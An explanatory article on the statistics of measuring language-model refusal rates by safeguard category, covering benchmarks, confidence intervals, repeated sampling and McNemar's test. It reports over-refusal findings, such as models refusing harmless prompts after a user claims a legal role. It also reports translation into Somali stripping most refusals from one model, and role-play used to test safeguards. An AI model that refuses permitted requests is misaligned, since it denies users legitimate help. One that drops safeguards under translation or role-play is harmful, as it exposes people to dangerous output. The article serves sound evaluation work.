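# Measuring refusals by category when a language model rarely refuses

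## What a refusal grid shows and where it runs short of data

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, and a refusal evaluation measures how often a model does so. Evaluators usually want more than one figure for the whole model, so they sort their test prompts into safeguard categories and publish a table of each model's refusal rate in each category. A safeguard category is a class of request that a safety policy or benchmark treats together, such as weapons, hate speech or professional advice.

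That table is the grid, and each of its cells holds one model's results in one category under one condition, such as one language or one system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message).

### From prompts to a rate

To fill a cell, an evaluator collects prompts in the category, sends them to the model and passes the responses to a judge, which labels each one as a refusal or not. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for phrases like "I cannot", or another language model. If the judge finds *r* refusals among *n* prompts, the refusal count is *r* and the refusal rate is *r*/*n*. The base refusal rate is the rate measured before the evaluator changes the prompts or the model.

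*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) is one of the standard benchmarks of this kind. Xie, Qi and colleagues merged the categories of ten earlier datasets into 44 finer ones, from hate speech to unqualified legal advice, and gave each ten unsafe prompts, 440 in all. They used equal numbers because the earlier datasets were lopsided, with nearly three times as many prompts on fraud as on self-harm. To judge responses, they fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral 7B, on 2,640 human-labelled responses. Its agreement with human labels was 0.81 by Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, compared with 0.37 for simple keyword matching.

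How the judge defines refusal matters as much as how well it agrees with people. Xie and colleagues count any response without substantial content that helps with the request as a refusal, including gibberish. The judge prompt in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) groups evasion with open refusal. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical question answering in nine languages, uses a much narrower definition, under which the model must explicitly decline and give no substantive information.

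These choices can change a refusal rate greatly. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small models on 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali, and gave the judge a third label, "unclear", for empty, incoherent or off-topic output. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 7 of the Somali prompts, complied with 12 and gave unclear output on 81. Dahir therefore reports a refusal rate of 7%, but the same responses would score about 88% under the SORRY-Bench definition. Refusal rates from two grids are comparable only if their definitions match.

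### Why break the results down at all

An average refusal rate can hide a category that has no safeguard. A model that refuses everything in nine equal categories and nothing in the tenth still averages 90%. Real results are less extreme but also vary widely by category. Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) wrote safety prompts in Kazakh across eleven categories for *KZ-SafetyPrompts* and tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 91 from each. GPT-4o refused 28.2% of the prompts overall, but the rate by category ranged from 5.5% (5 refusals) to 53.8% (49 refusals).

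The breakdown also helps to explain a change between two models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the share of harmful prompts on which the model did not facilitate the harm, which is a wider measure than refusal because it also counts safe redirections. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% and the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34%. The averages alone don't show that most of this gap came from one of the 16 policy areas, illegal substances.

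A low refusal rate can be good or bad, depending on whether the prompts are safe. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts that resemble them. A version of Mistral 7B without a safety prompt fully refused only 2 of the safe prompts, which is close to ideal, but it also fully refused only 47 of the unsafe ones. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports a similar pattern in African languages. Models seldom refused safe prompts, and in most of the languages they seldom refused unsafe ones either. Models refused English translations of those unsafe prompts more often.

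People disagree about whether a model should refuse many of the prompts between these cases. Most of the models that Xie and colleagues tested readily gave legal advice, while Gemini-1.5-Flash refused all ten requests for it, and the benchmark's designers accept that some developers will want their models to answer. The Kazakh prompts imitate questions from children and teenagers, and one of the self-harm examples asks whom to talk to about wanting to hurt oneself, which a model would be wrong to refuse. Evaluators therefore have to read the prompts before calling a 5% refusal rate good or bad. Five refusals in 91 responses provide the same amount of statistical information whether the evaluator hoped for none or for all 91.

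### How small the cells are

SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per category, so one changed response moves a cell's refusal rate by ten percentage points. XSTest has 25 safe prompts in each of ten types, including figures of speech, definitions and historical events, so one changed response moves a type's rate by four points.

Many of those cells were empty. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe prompts, and 13 of those were in one type, questions about the private details of fictional characters. Seven of the ten types had no full refusals. For the Mistral model without a safety prompt, Röttger and colleagues found two full refusals and two partial ones (a partial refusal mixes declining with answering), and saw "no clear pattern" in them. Four refusals are probably too few to show a pattern across ten types.

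The models in that study are old, but the benchmark is still in use. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page covers results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models well. Better scores on the safe prompts, which models should answer, mean even fewer refusals to study. Developers' own tests of harmful content have a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company moved to harder prompts drawn from real use because its standard tests by category had become relatively saturated.

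Adding models, languages or conditions to a study creates more cells but doesn't put more responses in each one. Xie and colleagues reworded their 440 prompts in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, persuasion and translation, which produced 8,800 more prompts. Each combination of category and rewording still has only ten prompts, and a model tested on all of them has 924 cells instead of 44. Dahir collected 800 responses across seven categories, four models and two languages, which leaves 10 to 20 in each of 56 cells. He calls the category figures "directional" and plots them as colours without printing the values, which seems right for cells this small.

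More prompts help less than one might expect when refusals are rare. *HealMed* has 400 responses for each model in each language, many times what most category grids have. GPT-4o refused 16 of its 3,600 questions (0.44%), with 14 of those refusals in Swahili and Zulu and only two in the other seven languages combined. Across all nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused twice, o4-mini once and Gemini-3-Flash never.

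### Three things to ask of a cell

Whether a cell with few or no refusals has too little data depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. The simplest measure is the refusal rate, and every response counts towards it, refusal or not. Gemini-3-Flash's zero refusals in 3,600 responses is therefore a well-measured result, and a welcome one for ordinary medical questions. Zero in ten is also a measurement, but a much more uncertain one.

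An evaluator may instead want to measure how refusals change when the same requests arrive in another language, under a different system prompt or inside a role-play. In Dahir's study, for example, Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 harmful prompts in English but only 7 in Somali. The experiment could show a drop of 93 because the model refused every prompt in English. If it had refused only 3 there, translation could have removed at most 3 refusals. An increase can be measured even from a baseline of zero, but only if the model refuses some prompts in the second condition. If it refuses none in either condition, the evaluator learns that the rate stayed low but not whether a safeguard would have held.

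Describing the refusals, by counting how many apologise, give a reason or offer something safer, takes the most data. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 16 models, using 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories with at least ten prompts in each. A judge first decided whether the model had complied, and only the responses that did not comply were assessed for reasons and tone. Across all the models, 95% of responses in the violent crimes category did not comply, against 47% for specialised advice. For one model with ten prompts, a rate of 47% leaves about five refusals to describe. Pooling 16 models gave the study enough refusals to compare categories, but the results describe models in general.

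Pooling doesn't help when the question is about one model. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions about pictures of people, sorts refusals into blank responses, safety disclaimers and explicit declines. This breakdown works for two of the six models, which refused between 35% and 65% of the time, depending on the model and the demographic group in the picture. The other four refused at most 2.2% of the time, and the audit doesn't break down their refusals because the counts are "too small for meaningful decomposition".

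A conditional measure is a statistic that an evaluator computes only over the refusals, such as the share that contain an apology or the share that disappear after translation. Its denominator is the refusal count, however many prompts went into the cell. A low refusal rate and a shortage of refusals therefore need separate names. The rate is a finding about the model that more prompts will make more precise, while the shortage limits what else anyone can learn from that cell.

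### An example grid

The grid below is invented, and the later calculations use it. It shows one model under one condition, with 40 prompts in each of six categories. Each cell has four times as many prompts as a cell in SORRY-Bench.

| Category | Prompts | Refusals | Base refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Computer intrusion | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Hate speech | 40 | 34 | 85% |
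| Self-harm instructions | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Regulated professional advice | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Political persuasion | 40 | 0 | 0% |

Regulated professional advice means legal, medical or financial guidance that normally requires a licence. Political persuasion means requests to write material that would sway voters. Overall, the model refuses 140 of 240 prompts, or 58%, but this rate is not representative of any of the six categories.

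The grid is complete as a table of refusal rates. Each of the six rows is based on 40 responses, and the last two support the conclusion that this model seldom refuses such requests. Whether it should refuse them more often is a policy question.

Suppose the evaluator now places every prompt inside a role-play and counts how many of the original refusals remain. The weapons row has 38 refusals to test. The professional advice row has two, so the remaining share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single response can move it by 50 percentage points. The political persuasion row has none, so the share is zero divided by zero and there is no result to report. A careless script might still print 0%, as if the role-play had defeated every safeguard, or count "no refusals lost" and print 100%, as if every safeguard had held.

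## How uncertain a refusal rate is when refusals are few

In the professional advice row of the example grid, the model refused 2 of 40 prompts, a rate of 5%. A different 40 prompts on the same subject could easily have given another figure. The model's true rate is the share it would refuse of all the prompts of that kind that the evaluator might have written. If the true rate is 5%, an evaluator using 40 prompts will see no refusals 13% of the time and four or more 14% of the time.

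A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure that is meant to capture the true refusal rate in 95% of repeated evaluations. The percentage the procedure achieves in practice, called its coverage, can be much lower. The standard procedures also assume that the prompts are independent random draws from the wider pool, but evaluators rarely choose prompts that way. The interval doesn't account for any bias in their choice or for the judge's mistakes.

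### Four intervals for two refusals in forty

Let p be the observed rate *r*/*n*, and let z be 1.96, the number of standard errors on either side of the mean that takes in 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The textbook interval, also known as the Wald interval, is

p ± z √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the typical distance between the observed refusal rate p in n prompts and the true rate. For 2 refusals in 40 prompts it is 3.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, runs from −1.8% to 11.8%. This method gives an impossible negative lower limit for any count from one to three in 40, because it assumes that the error is equally likely to fall on either side, even though a rate near zero has far more room above it than below.

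The Wilson interval keeps every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, and it computes the standard error from the candidate instead of from the observed rate. Solving for the two end points gives

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 2 in 40 the range is 1.4% to 16.5%. Its centre is 8.9%, well above the observed 5%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the true rate at which two or fewer refusals in 40 would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which two or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Software finds both from the beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1:

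lower = 2.5th percentile of Beta(r, n − r + 1)

upper = 97.5th percentile of Beta(r + 1, n − r)

This gives 0.6% to 16.9%. (With no refusals, the lower limit is zero.)

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, the distribution after the test is

Beta(r + 1, n − r + 1)

and the middle 95% of it runs from 1.5% to 16.5%. Someone who accepts that prior can say there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in this range. A confidence interval doesn't license that statement, although people often read it that way.

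| Method | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Wald) | −1.8% to 11.8% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.4% to 16.5% | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 27.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.6% to 16.9% | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 30.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.5% to 16.5% | 0.1% to 8.6% | 0.2% to 28.5% |

The last three methods nearly agree, and statisticians have only mild preferences among them. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports coverage for a wide range of rates and sample sizes. Clopper-Pearson's coverage was almost always above 95%. Wilson's was usually within 2.5 points of 95%, and its lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. The paper settles on a fourth method, the Agresti-Coull interval, but treats every method except the normal interval as reasonable. Clopper-Pearson makes sense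 when an evaluator needs guaranteed coverage, and Wilson is a good default otherwise.

### When the model refuses nothing

In the political persuasion row, the model refused none of the 40 prompts. The normal interval for that refusal rate has zero width, even though 40 prompts are too few to show that the model never refuses such requests. The other methods give an upper limit near 9%.

If the true refusal rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no refusals in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. For 40 prompts it gives 7.5%, close to the exact 7.2%. Both are lower than the 8.8% in the table because they are one-sided limits, which put the whole 5% risk of error above the limit. The two-sided interval puts only 2.5% there, so its shortcut is 3.7/*n*.

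Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to harmful outputs. Zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives a one-sided upper limit of 0.57%, and she recommends publishing that limit instead of only stating that testers observed no harm. Evaluators should do the same for refusals, because the limit depends heavily on the sample size. Gemini-3-Flash's zero refusals in 3,600 medical responses put its rate below about 0.08%, if the responses are independent. Zero refusals in 10 responses, the most that a SORRY-Bench category can provide, is compatible with a true rate of almost a third.

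Some published grids already report this uncertainty. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of protective interventions by chatbots, has 30 responses in each cell and gives a Wilson interval for every cell. For cells with an observed rate of zero, the interval is 0% to 11.4%.

If no prompt produces a refusal, the lower confidence limit on the refusal rate stays at zero however many prompts the evaluator adds. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a serious limitation of Clopper-Pearson for rare behaviour, because getting a lower limit above zero can require an extremely large sample. A sample with no refusals can therefore show that refusals are rare, but not whether the model ever refuses.

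### Why the refusal count matters more than the prompt count

In the example grid, the weapons row (38 of 40) and the professional advice row (2 of 40) have the same standard error, 3.4 percentage points. That is small relative to the 95% refusal rate for weapons, but about two-thirds of the 5% rate for professional advice.

The relative standard error expresses this by dividing the standard error by the rate:

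√( (1 − p) / (np) )

The relative standard error is 4% for weapons and 69% for professional advice. The term np in the denominator of its formula is the expected number of refusals. When refusals are rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so the relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the refusal count. It is 69% for two refusals in 40 prompts and 71% for two in 4,000. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 refusals, whether they come from 1,000 prompts or 100,000.

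McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, turn this into a rule for planning. They choose a relative margin of error, ε, and solve the normal formula for the number of observations:

n = z²(1 − p) / (ε²p)

Multiplying the required number of prompts by the refusal rate p gives the expected number of refusals. For a margin of plus or minus half the rate, the loosest recommended, this is about 15 refusals at any low rate. The number of prompts needed to collect them rises as refusals become rarer, from about 140 at a true rate of 10% to about 1,500 at 1% and about 15,000 at 0.1%. A margin of plus or minus a tenth of the rate, the strictest recommended, needs around 380 refusals.

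An evaluator has to guess the refusal rate before choosing a sample size, and a wrong guess can make the sample too small. Someone who guesses 50% and wants a margin of four percentage points will collect about 600 observations. If the true rate is 0.1%, McGrath and Burke calculate that the normal interval will contain it only 45% of the time. In the other 55% of cases, the sample contains no refusals, so the interval has zero width.

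They also find that the usual methods perform similarly once the sample is large enough for a sensible relative margin. The choice of formula therefore seems to matter less than the sample size. Replacing the normal interval with Wilson's fixes an error, but it doesn't make up for having only two refusals.

Whether relative precision matters depends on the purpose. Two refusals in 40 requests for professional advice are enough to show that a model refuses fewer than one in five, because the upper limit is 16.9%. Showing that a new version refuses twice as often as the old one takes many more refusals. In the 4,000-prompt cell with two refusals, the absolute rate is measured very precisely, with a Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 0.18%, but there are too few refusals to tell whether the rate has doubled.

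### How far the common shortcuts fall short

The normal interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are nearly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well the interval works for small evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate, and repeated the exercise with five random seeds.

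Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated level throughout. Bowyer and colleagues argue that there is no reason to risk using the normal interval, because the alternatives are as easy to compute and are no worse on large datasets. They don't claim that the normal interval becomes safe above a fixed size.

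The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over simulations that spread the true rates evenly from 0 to 1, and the normal interval works better for most of those rates than for rates near 0. For a true rate of 5% and 40 prompts, its coverage is about 87%. Nearly all the misses come from the 13% of samples with no refusals.

The bootstrap is the other common shortcut. It draws a new sample at random from the observed responses, with replacement, and recomputes the rate. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The bootstrap needs no formula and works for almost any statistic, but it can only reuse responses already collected. If all 40 responses are non-refusals, every resample contains only non-refusals and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

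Dahir had this problem with refusal rates of 100%. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each refused all 100 English prompts, so all 10,000 bootstrap resamples gave a rate of 100%. He reported Wilson intervals of 96% to 100% for those two rates and explained why, but kept bootstrap intervals for the others. Aya-23-8B refused 5 of 100 Somali prompts, for which the bootstrap interval was 1% to 10% and the Wilson interval would be 2.2% to 11.2%. Using Wilson intervals for every rate would have been slightly better, since the bootstrap becomes unreliable before its interval shrinks to a single value.

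*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a Python package that picks statistical methods for small evaluations, and supports its choices with simulations. For yes-or-no outcomes, the simulations used 12 true rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of rate and sample size. The ordinary bootstrap's nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 69% of the time with 15 items, 88% with 50 and 91% with 100. In the worst combination of rate and sample size, it contained the true rate 17% of the time. Averaged over all sample sizes, the Wilson interval contained the true rate 95% of the time and the Clopper-Pearson interval 98%.

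Extreme rates probably cause most of the bootstrap's poor coverage. At a true rate of 2%, a sample of 50 contains no events 36% of the time. The bootstrap did better when Arawjo drew samples from real benchmark results instead, with 94% coverage at 50 items. An evaluator measuring a refusal rate near 40% could use it without much harm, but it does worst in cells with few refusals.

Comparing the same prompts before and after a change is even harder, because only the prompts whose label changes carry information about the difference, and there may be very few of them. In Arawjo's simulations of such paired data, bootstrap intervals contained the true difference 83% of the time with 50 items, and no bootstrap variant reached 95% even with 100. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for this case. Arawjo prefers an older adjusted formula by Bonett and Price, whose intervals contained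 the true difference at least 90% of the time in every simulated setting.

### Repeated samples of a prompt are not new prompts

Running each prompt several times adds responses to a cell without requiring new prompts. Two runs of the same prompt can give different results because language models choose their words partly at random, to a degree that developers set with a parameter called temperature.

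A model usually responds in the same way when it is sent the same prompt again. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures, and had a judge label each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of prompts received more than one label across the five runs, depending on the model. At temperature 1.0, the most random setting, 12% to 24% did, so at least three-quarters of the prompts still received the same label all five times. Larsen reasonably argues that a single run is not enough to know how a model treats a particular prompt, but four more runs of that prompt add very little information about how the model treats the category.

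The design effect measures how much information the repetition wastes. If each prompt has m responses, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the intra-cluster correlation. This is 0 when responses to one prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and 1 when they are always identical. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests refusals in biology. It includes 15 prompts that any model with working safeguards should refuse, with five responses sampled for each. Suppose a model refuses all 75 times. If the responses are treated as independent, the Wilson lower limit for the refusal rate is 95.1%. If the five responses to each prompt always agree, the design effect is 5, so the effective sample size is 15 and the lower limit is 79.6%. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation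 of 0.5, the effective sample size is 25 and the lower limit is about 87%.

The middle figure is only a rough guide. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into Clopper-Pearson, which needs a whole number of independent trials. She recommends reporting the exact interval on the raw counts alongside one from a model that lets the rate vary between prompts. If the model refused every time in a cell, ρ can't be estimated because the responses don't vary. The cautious choice is then to count prompts instead of responses and report 15 out of 15.

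Researchers widely agree on using the prompt as the unit of analysis. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, trace this rule through ecology, survey research and economics. They also cite an analysis in which increasing the number of repeats from one to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

The same reasoning applies to prompts that share a template or paraphrase one another. A SORRY-Bench category yields 210 responses when all rewordings are included, but if the correlation between versions of a prompt were 0.5, those responses would give only about as much information as 19 independent ones. *Not the Same Protector* is an extreme example because all 30 responses in a cell are to one scenario. The study therefore warns that its intervals describe variation within that cell and don't extend to other scenarios.

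Readers sometimes can't determine the unit from published figures. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found four for which the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal. This gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't include the number of bad responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would experience.

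Sometimes the model is a better unit of analysis than the prompt. Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) were 21 times as high for models served through Anthropic's interface as for the others. The 95% interval for this odds ratio was 14.6 to 30.3 when allowing for correlation within prompts, and 5.7 to 77.6 when allowing for correlation within models. The wider interval is better for comparing providers, because that comparison depends on how many models each provider contributes, and only four of the 19 were Anthropic's. It may still be too narrow. Didenko and colleagues note that with 11 to 20 models, tests designed to have a 5% false-positive rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%.

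### Small cells at both ends of a ranking

Readers of a grid naturally look for the highest and lowest categories. In a grid of small cells, chance can produce both.

Suppose a model refuses exactly 30% of requests in each of 44 categories, and an evaluator tests ten prompts in each. There is a 72% chance that at least one category will show no refusals, and an 88% chance that at least one will show a refusal rate of 60% or more. The table would then appear to show no safeguard in one area and a strong one in another, although the true refusal rate is the same in both. With 100 prompts per category, the observed rates would typically run from about 20% to 40%. If a table includes some categories with ten prompts and others with 100, most of the extreme rates will come from those with ten.

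Larsen's ranking of harm categories by stability may partly reflect small samples. He sorted the prompts into 12 categories and counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Self-harm was the most stable category, with no unstable prompts, and he suggests that safety training gives clear guidance there. But the category had only 15 prompts, and zero in 15 is compatible with a true rate of unstable prompts of up to 22%. The observed rates for misinformation and hacking were 20% and 22%. His explanation may be correct, but the ranking is weak evidence for it. Sampling error can't plausibly explain the result for copyright, the least stable category, where 89% of the 112 prompts were unstable.

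In Dahir's results, averaged over four models, the gap between English and Somali refusal rates was largest for privacy, at 80 percentage points, followed by harmful instructions at 76. The two categories differ by only 4 points, and the privacy figure is based on just ten prompts.

The difference between the bottom two rows of the example grid, which have two refusals and none, could also be chance. If the model treated both categories identically and refused two of their 80 prompts, both refusals would fall in the same category 49% of the time, so the grid gives no real reason to rank one category above the other.

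### Estimates that become infinite

Some statistics fail when a cell contains all refusals or none. In the example grid, the odds of refusal are 2/38 for professional advice and 0/40 for political persuasion. Calculating the odds ratio means dividing the first by the second, which is zero, so the estimate is infinite.

Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, has the same problem when a category has no refusals. It estimates the logarithm of the odds of refusal for each category, and ordinary fitting chooses the values that make the observed data most probable. With no refusals, a lower value always fits better, so there is no finite best estimate. Software may stop with an error, or it may print a huge coefficient with a huge standard error, and a reader could mistake the coefficient for evidence of a strong effect.

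Ability scores behave the same way. Stanford AIMS Lab fitted a Rasch model to 7,200 human-labelled responses from the benchmark that Xie and colleagues built. In a Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct response are the language model's ability minus the item's difficulty, and this one also adjusts for how the request was worded. Eight of the 31 language models responded the same way to every item, so their ability scores have no finite value, and the lab's chart places them at the edge. Two models at the same edge may differ considerably, but these responses can't show whether they do.

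The standard remedy is penalised regression, which subtracts a penalty for extreme coefficients and so always gives finite estimates. When comparing two categories, the best-known version, Firth's, amounts to adding half a refusal and half a non-refusal to each. The odds then become 2.5/38.5 and 0.5/40.5, and the odds ratio is 5.3, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.2 to more than 100.

Because that estimate is finite, an evaluator can keep the category in a larger statistical model instead of dropping it. But the estimate depends heavily on the penalty. Adding one refusal and one non-refusal to each category, instead of half of each, would lower the odds ratio from 5.3 to 3.2 with no change in the observed data.

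## Measures that cannot be computed without refusals

Suppose that, in the role-play test on the example grid, the model answers both professional advice requests that it refused before. The refusal rate falls by 5 percentage points. The number of refusals also falls by 100%, but the evidence for that figure is much weaker.

The change in the rate uses all 40 prompts. Its 95% interval, from the Bonett-Price formula, runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 4, which is wide but excludes a very large change. The share of refusals lost is a conditional measure based on two refusals, and its 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 16% to 100%. If the role-play removed 19 of the 38 refusals in the weapons row, the Wilson interval for the share lost would be 35% to 65%.

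The same problem affects any comparison that starts from a model's refusals, whether the change is a translation, a new system prompt or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples).

### How McNemar's test works

McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether a before-and-after change in yes-or-no results is larger than chance would produce. Let b be the number of prompts that the model refused only before the change, and c the number that it refused only afterwards. The test ignores prompts with the same label both times. If the change has no effect, each remaining prompt is equally likely to have switched in either direction, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided version calculates how often b + c coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts:

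p = 2 × P( X ≤ min(b, c) ), where X follows a Binomial(b + c, ½) distribution

with a maximum of 1. By convention, a result is significant when p is below 5%.

In the professional advice row, b is 2 and c is 0. The chance that two coin tosses both land heads is 0.25, and doubling that to include both landing tails gives p = 0.5. The "100% drop" in refusals is therefore no more surprising than two coin tosses giving the same result.

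Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, used this test to check whether attaching a blank white image to a request changes how often a model refuses it. They publish b and c for each comparison, so readers can recompute every p-value. On 100 harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, one small open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, refused nine only without the image and one only with it. That gives p = 0.021, which was no longer significant after they corrected for running ten such tests. With counts this small, the label on a single response can change the conclusion. Without the one new refusal, p would have been 0.004 and the result would have remained significant after the correction.

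A non-significant result may only mean that very few labels changed. Zhang and colleagues also compared one model on two hosting services, and only one to three of 100 prompts changed label. Three changes can't give a p-value below 0.25, so the test could not have found a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues rely instead on an interval that puts the difference between the services within 10 percentage points. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) omits McNemar's test for its smaller reasoning benchmarks because the test has too little power there. This seems sensible as long as the counts are published, since readers could easily mistake p = 0.5 for evidence that a role-play is harmless.

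### The smallest refusal count that can show a fall

A cell with k baseline refusals gives the strongest possible evidence of a fall when all k disappear and no new ones appear. Then b = k and c = 0, and the probability that k coin tosses all land on the named side is (½)ᵏ. Doubling it gives the lowest p-value the cell can produce:

p = 2 × (½)ᵏ = 2^(1−k)

| Baseline refusals, all lost | Lowest two-sided p |
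|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.0020 |
| 11 | 0.0010 |

A cell with fewer than six baseline refusals can never show a significant fall in refusals at the 5% level, whether it contains ten prompts or 5,000. Only refusals of distinct prompts count toward the six, because repeated refusals of the same prompt are not independent.

Testing every category requires more refusals in each one, because running more tests produces more false positives and the significance threshold has to be stricter to compensate. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For the 44 categories of SORRY-Bench, the threshold becomes 0.00114, and a category needs at least 11 refusals to reach it. The basic set has only ten prompts per category, so no category can reach the threshold even if the model refuses every prompt.

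Testing each category separately can miss even a complete loss of refusals. If a model refuses all 440 prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards, each category has p = 0.0020, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00114. Holm's method, a less strict correction used in several of these studies, also finds no significant category, because it first compares the smallest p-value with the same threshold. A single test on all 440 prompts would clearly detect the change.

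The Benjamini-Hochberg method handles this case better. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, and its threshold becomes easier to reach as more categories show an effect. All 44 falls would be significant under this method. Even if only two categories fell from ten refusals to none, both falls would be significant. But if only one category fell, the threshold would be the same as Bonferroni's.

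Six baseline refusals are enough to detect a loss only if all six disappear. If a role-play removes each refusal with probability one half, the chance that all six disappear is 1 in 64. An evaluator needs about 15 baseline refusals for an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size in a single test, assuming no new refusals appear. In the example grid, only the top four rows have that many.

### Why a rise is easier to detect

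These minimums apply only to decreases in refusals. An increase can be detected without any baseline refusals, because the model can start refusing prompts it answered before. In the political persuasion row, a rise from 0 to 6 refusals out of 40 would give p = 0.031.

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, found large increases in refusal rates that started very low. They gave four small open models 1,000 harmless prompts from five sensitive categories, with and without an opening sentence in which the user claims a legal role, such as counsel to a national supreme court. With the supreme court sentence, the model Apertus refused 25.1% of the prompts in French, up from 1.4%. In the "harmful" category, its refusal rate rose from 0% to 15% of 200 prompts, or about 30. If no prompt there went from refused to answered, the two-sided p-value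 for that category alone is about two in a billion.

Zhang and colleagues also detected increases within categories. They tested 30 prompts in each of ten categories on three models, and 17 of the 30 category-model comparisons remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 69 tests in the paper. To be significant after that correction, a comparison needed at least 12 of its 30 prompts to change label.

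Small increases remain hard to detect when refusals are rare. Kucherenko and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have limited power in such cases, particularly for Qwen 3, which refused 21 of the 1,000 English prompts at baseline. They write that none of the increases for Qwen 3 with a legal role reached significance, but their table gives a borderline corrected p of 0.045 for the defence lawyer sentence, with which refusals rose from 2.2% to 3.8%.

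The main tests pool the five categories, so a significant result doesn't show which categories increased. In German, Apertus's overall refusal rate rose significantly, from 1.9% to 3.5%. Its rate for sexual topics rose from 0% to 4%, while its rate for illegal activity stayed at 4%.

The test was also one-sided, so it could detect an increase in refusals but not a decrease. A one-sided test halves the p-value when the change goes in the expected direction, so five changes can be enough for significance instead of six. On 1,652 English paragraphs from court judgments, Gemma 4's refusals fell from about eight to one or two with the supreme court sentence, and the test returned p = 1. A two-sided test would have given a borderline result. An evaluator who cares about both lost safeguards and new over-refusal should use a two-sided test.

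### Refusals that disappear when nothing has changed

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of refusing each of 100 prompts, so one run produces about ten refusals. If the evaluator sends those ten prompts again with nothing changed, the model will refuse only about one of them. An evaluator who added a new system prompt between the runs might conclude that it had removed 90% of the refusals, even if it had no effect.

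This is regression to the mean. The evaluator selected those ten prompts because the model happened to refuse them in the first run, and it will probably comply with most of them in the second. The model will also refuse about nine of the other 90 prompts the second time, so the total stays near ten. If the evaluator reran all 100 prompts, about nine refusals would be lost and nine gained, and McNemar's test would correctly give p = 1. If the evaluator reran only the ten refused prompts, nine would be lost and none gained, and the test would give p = 0.004.

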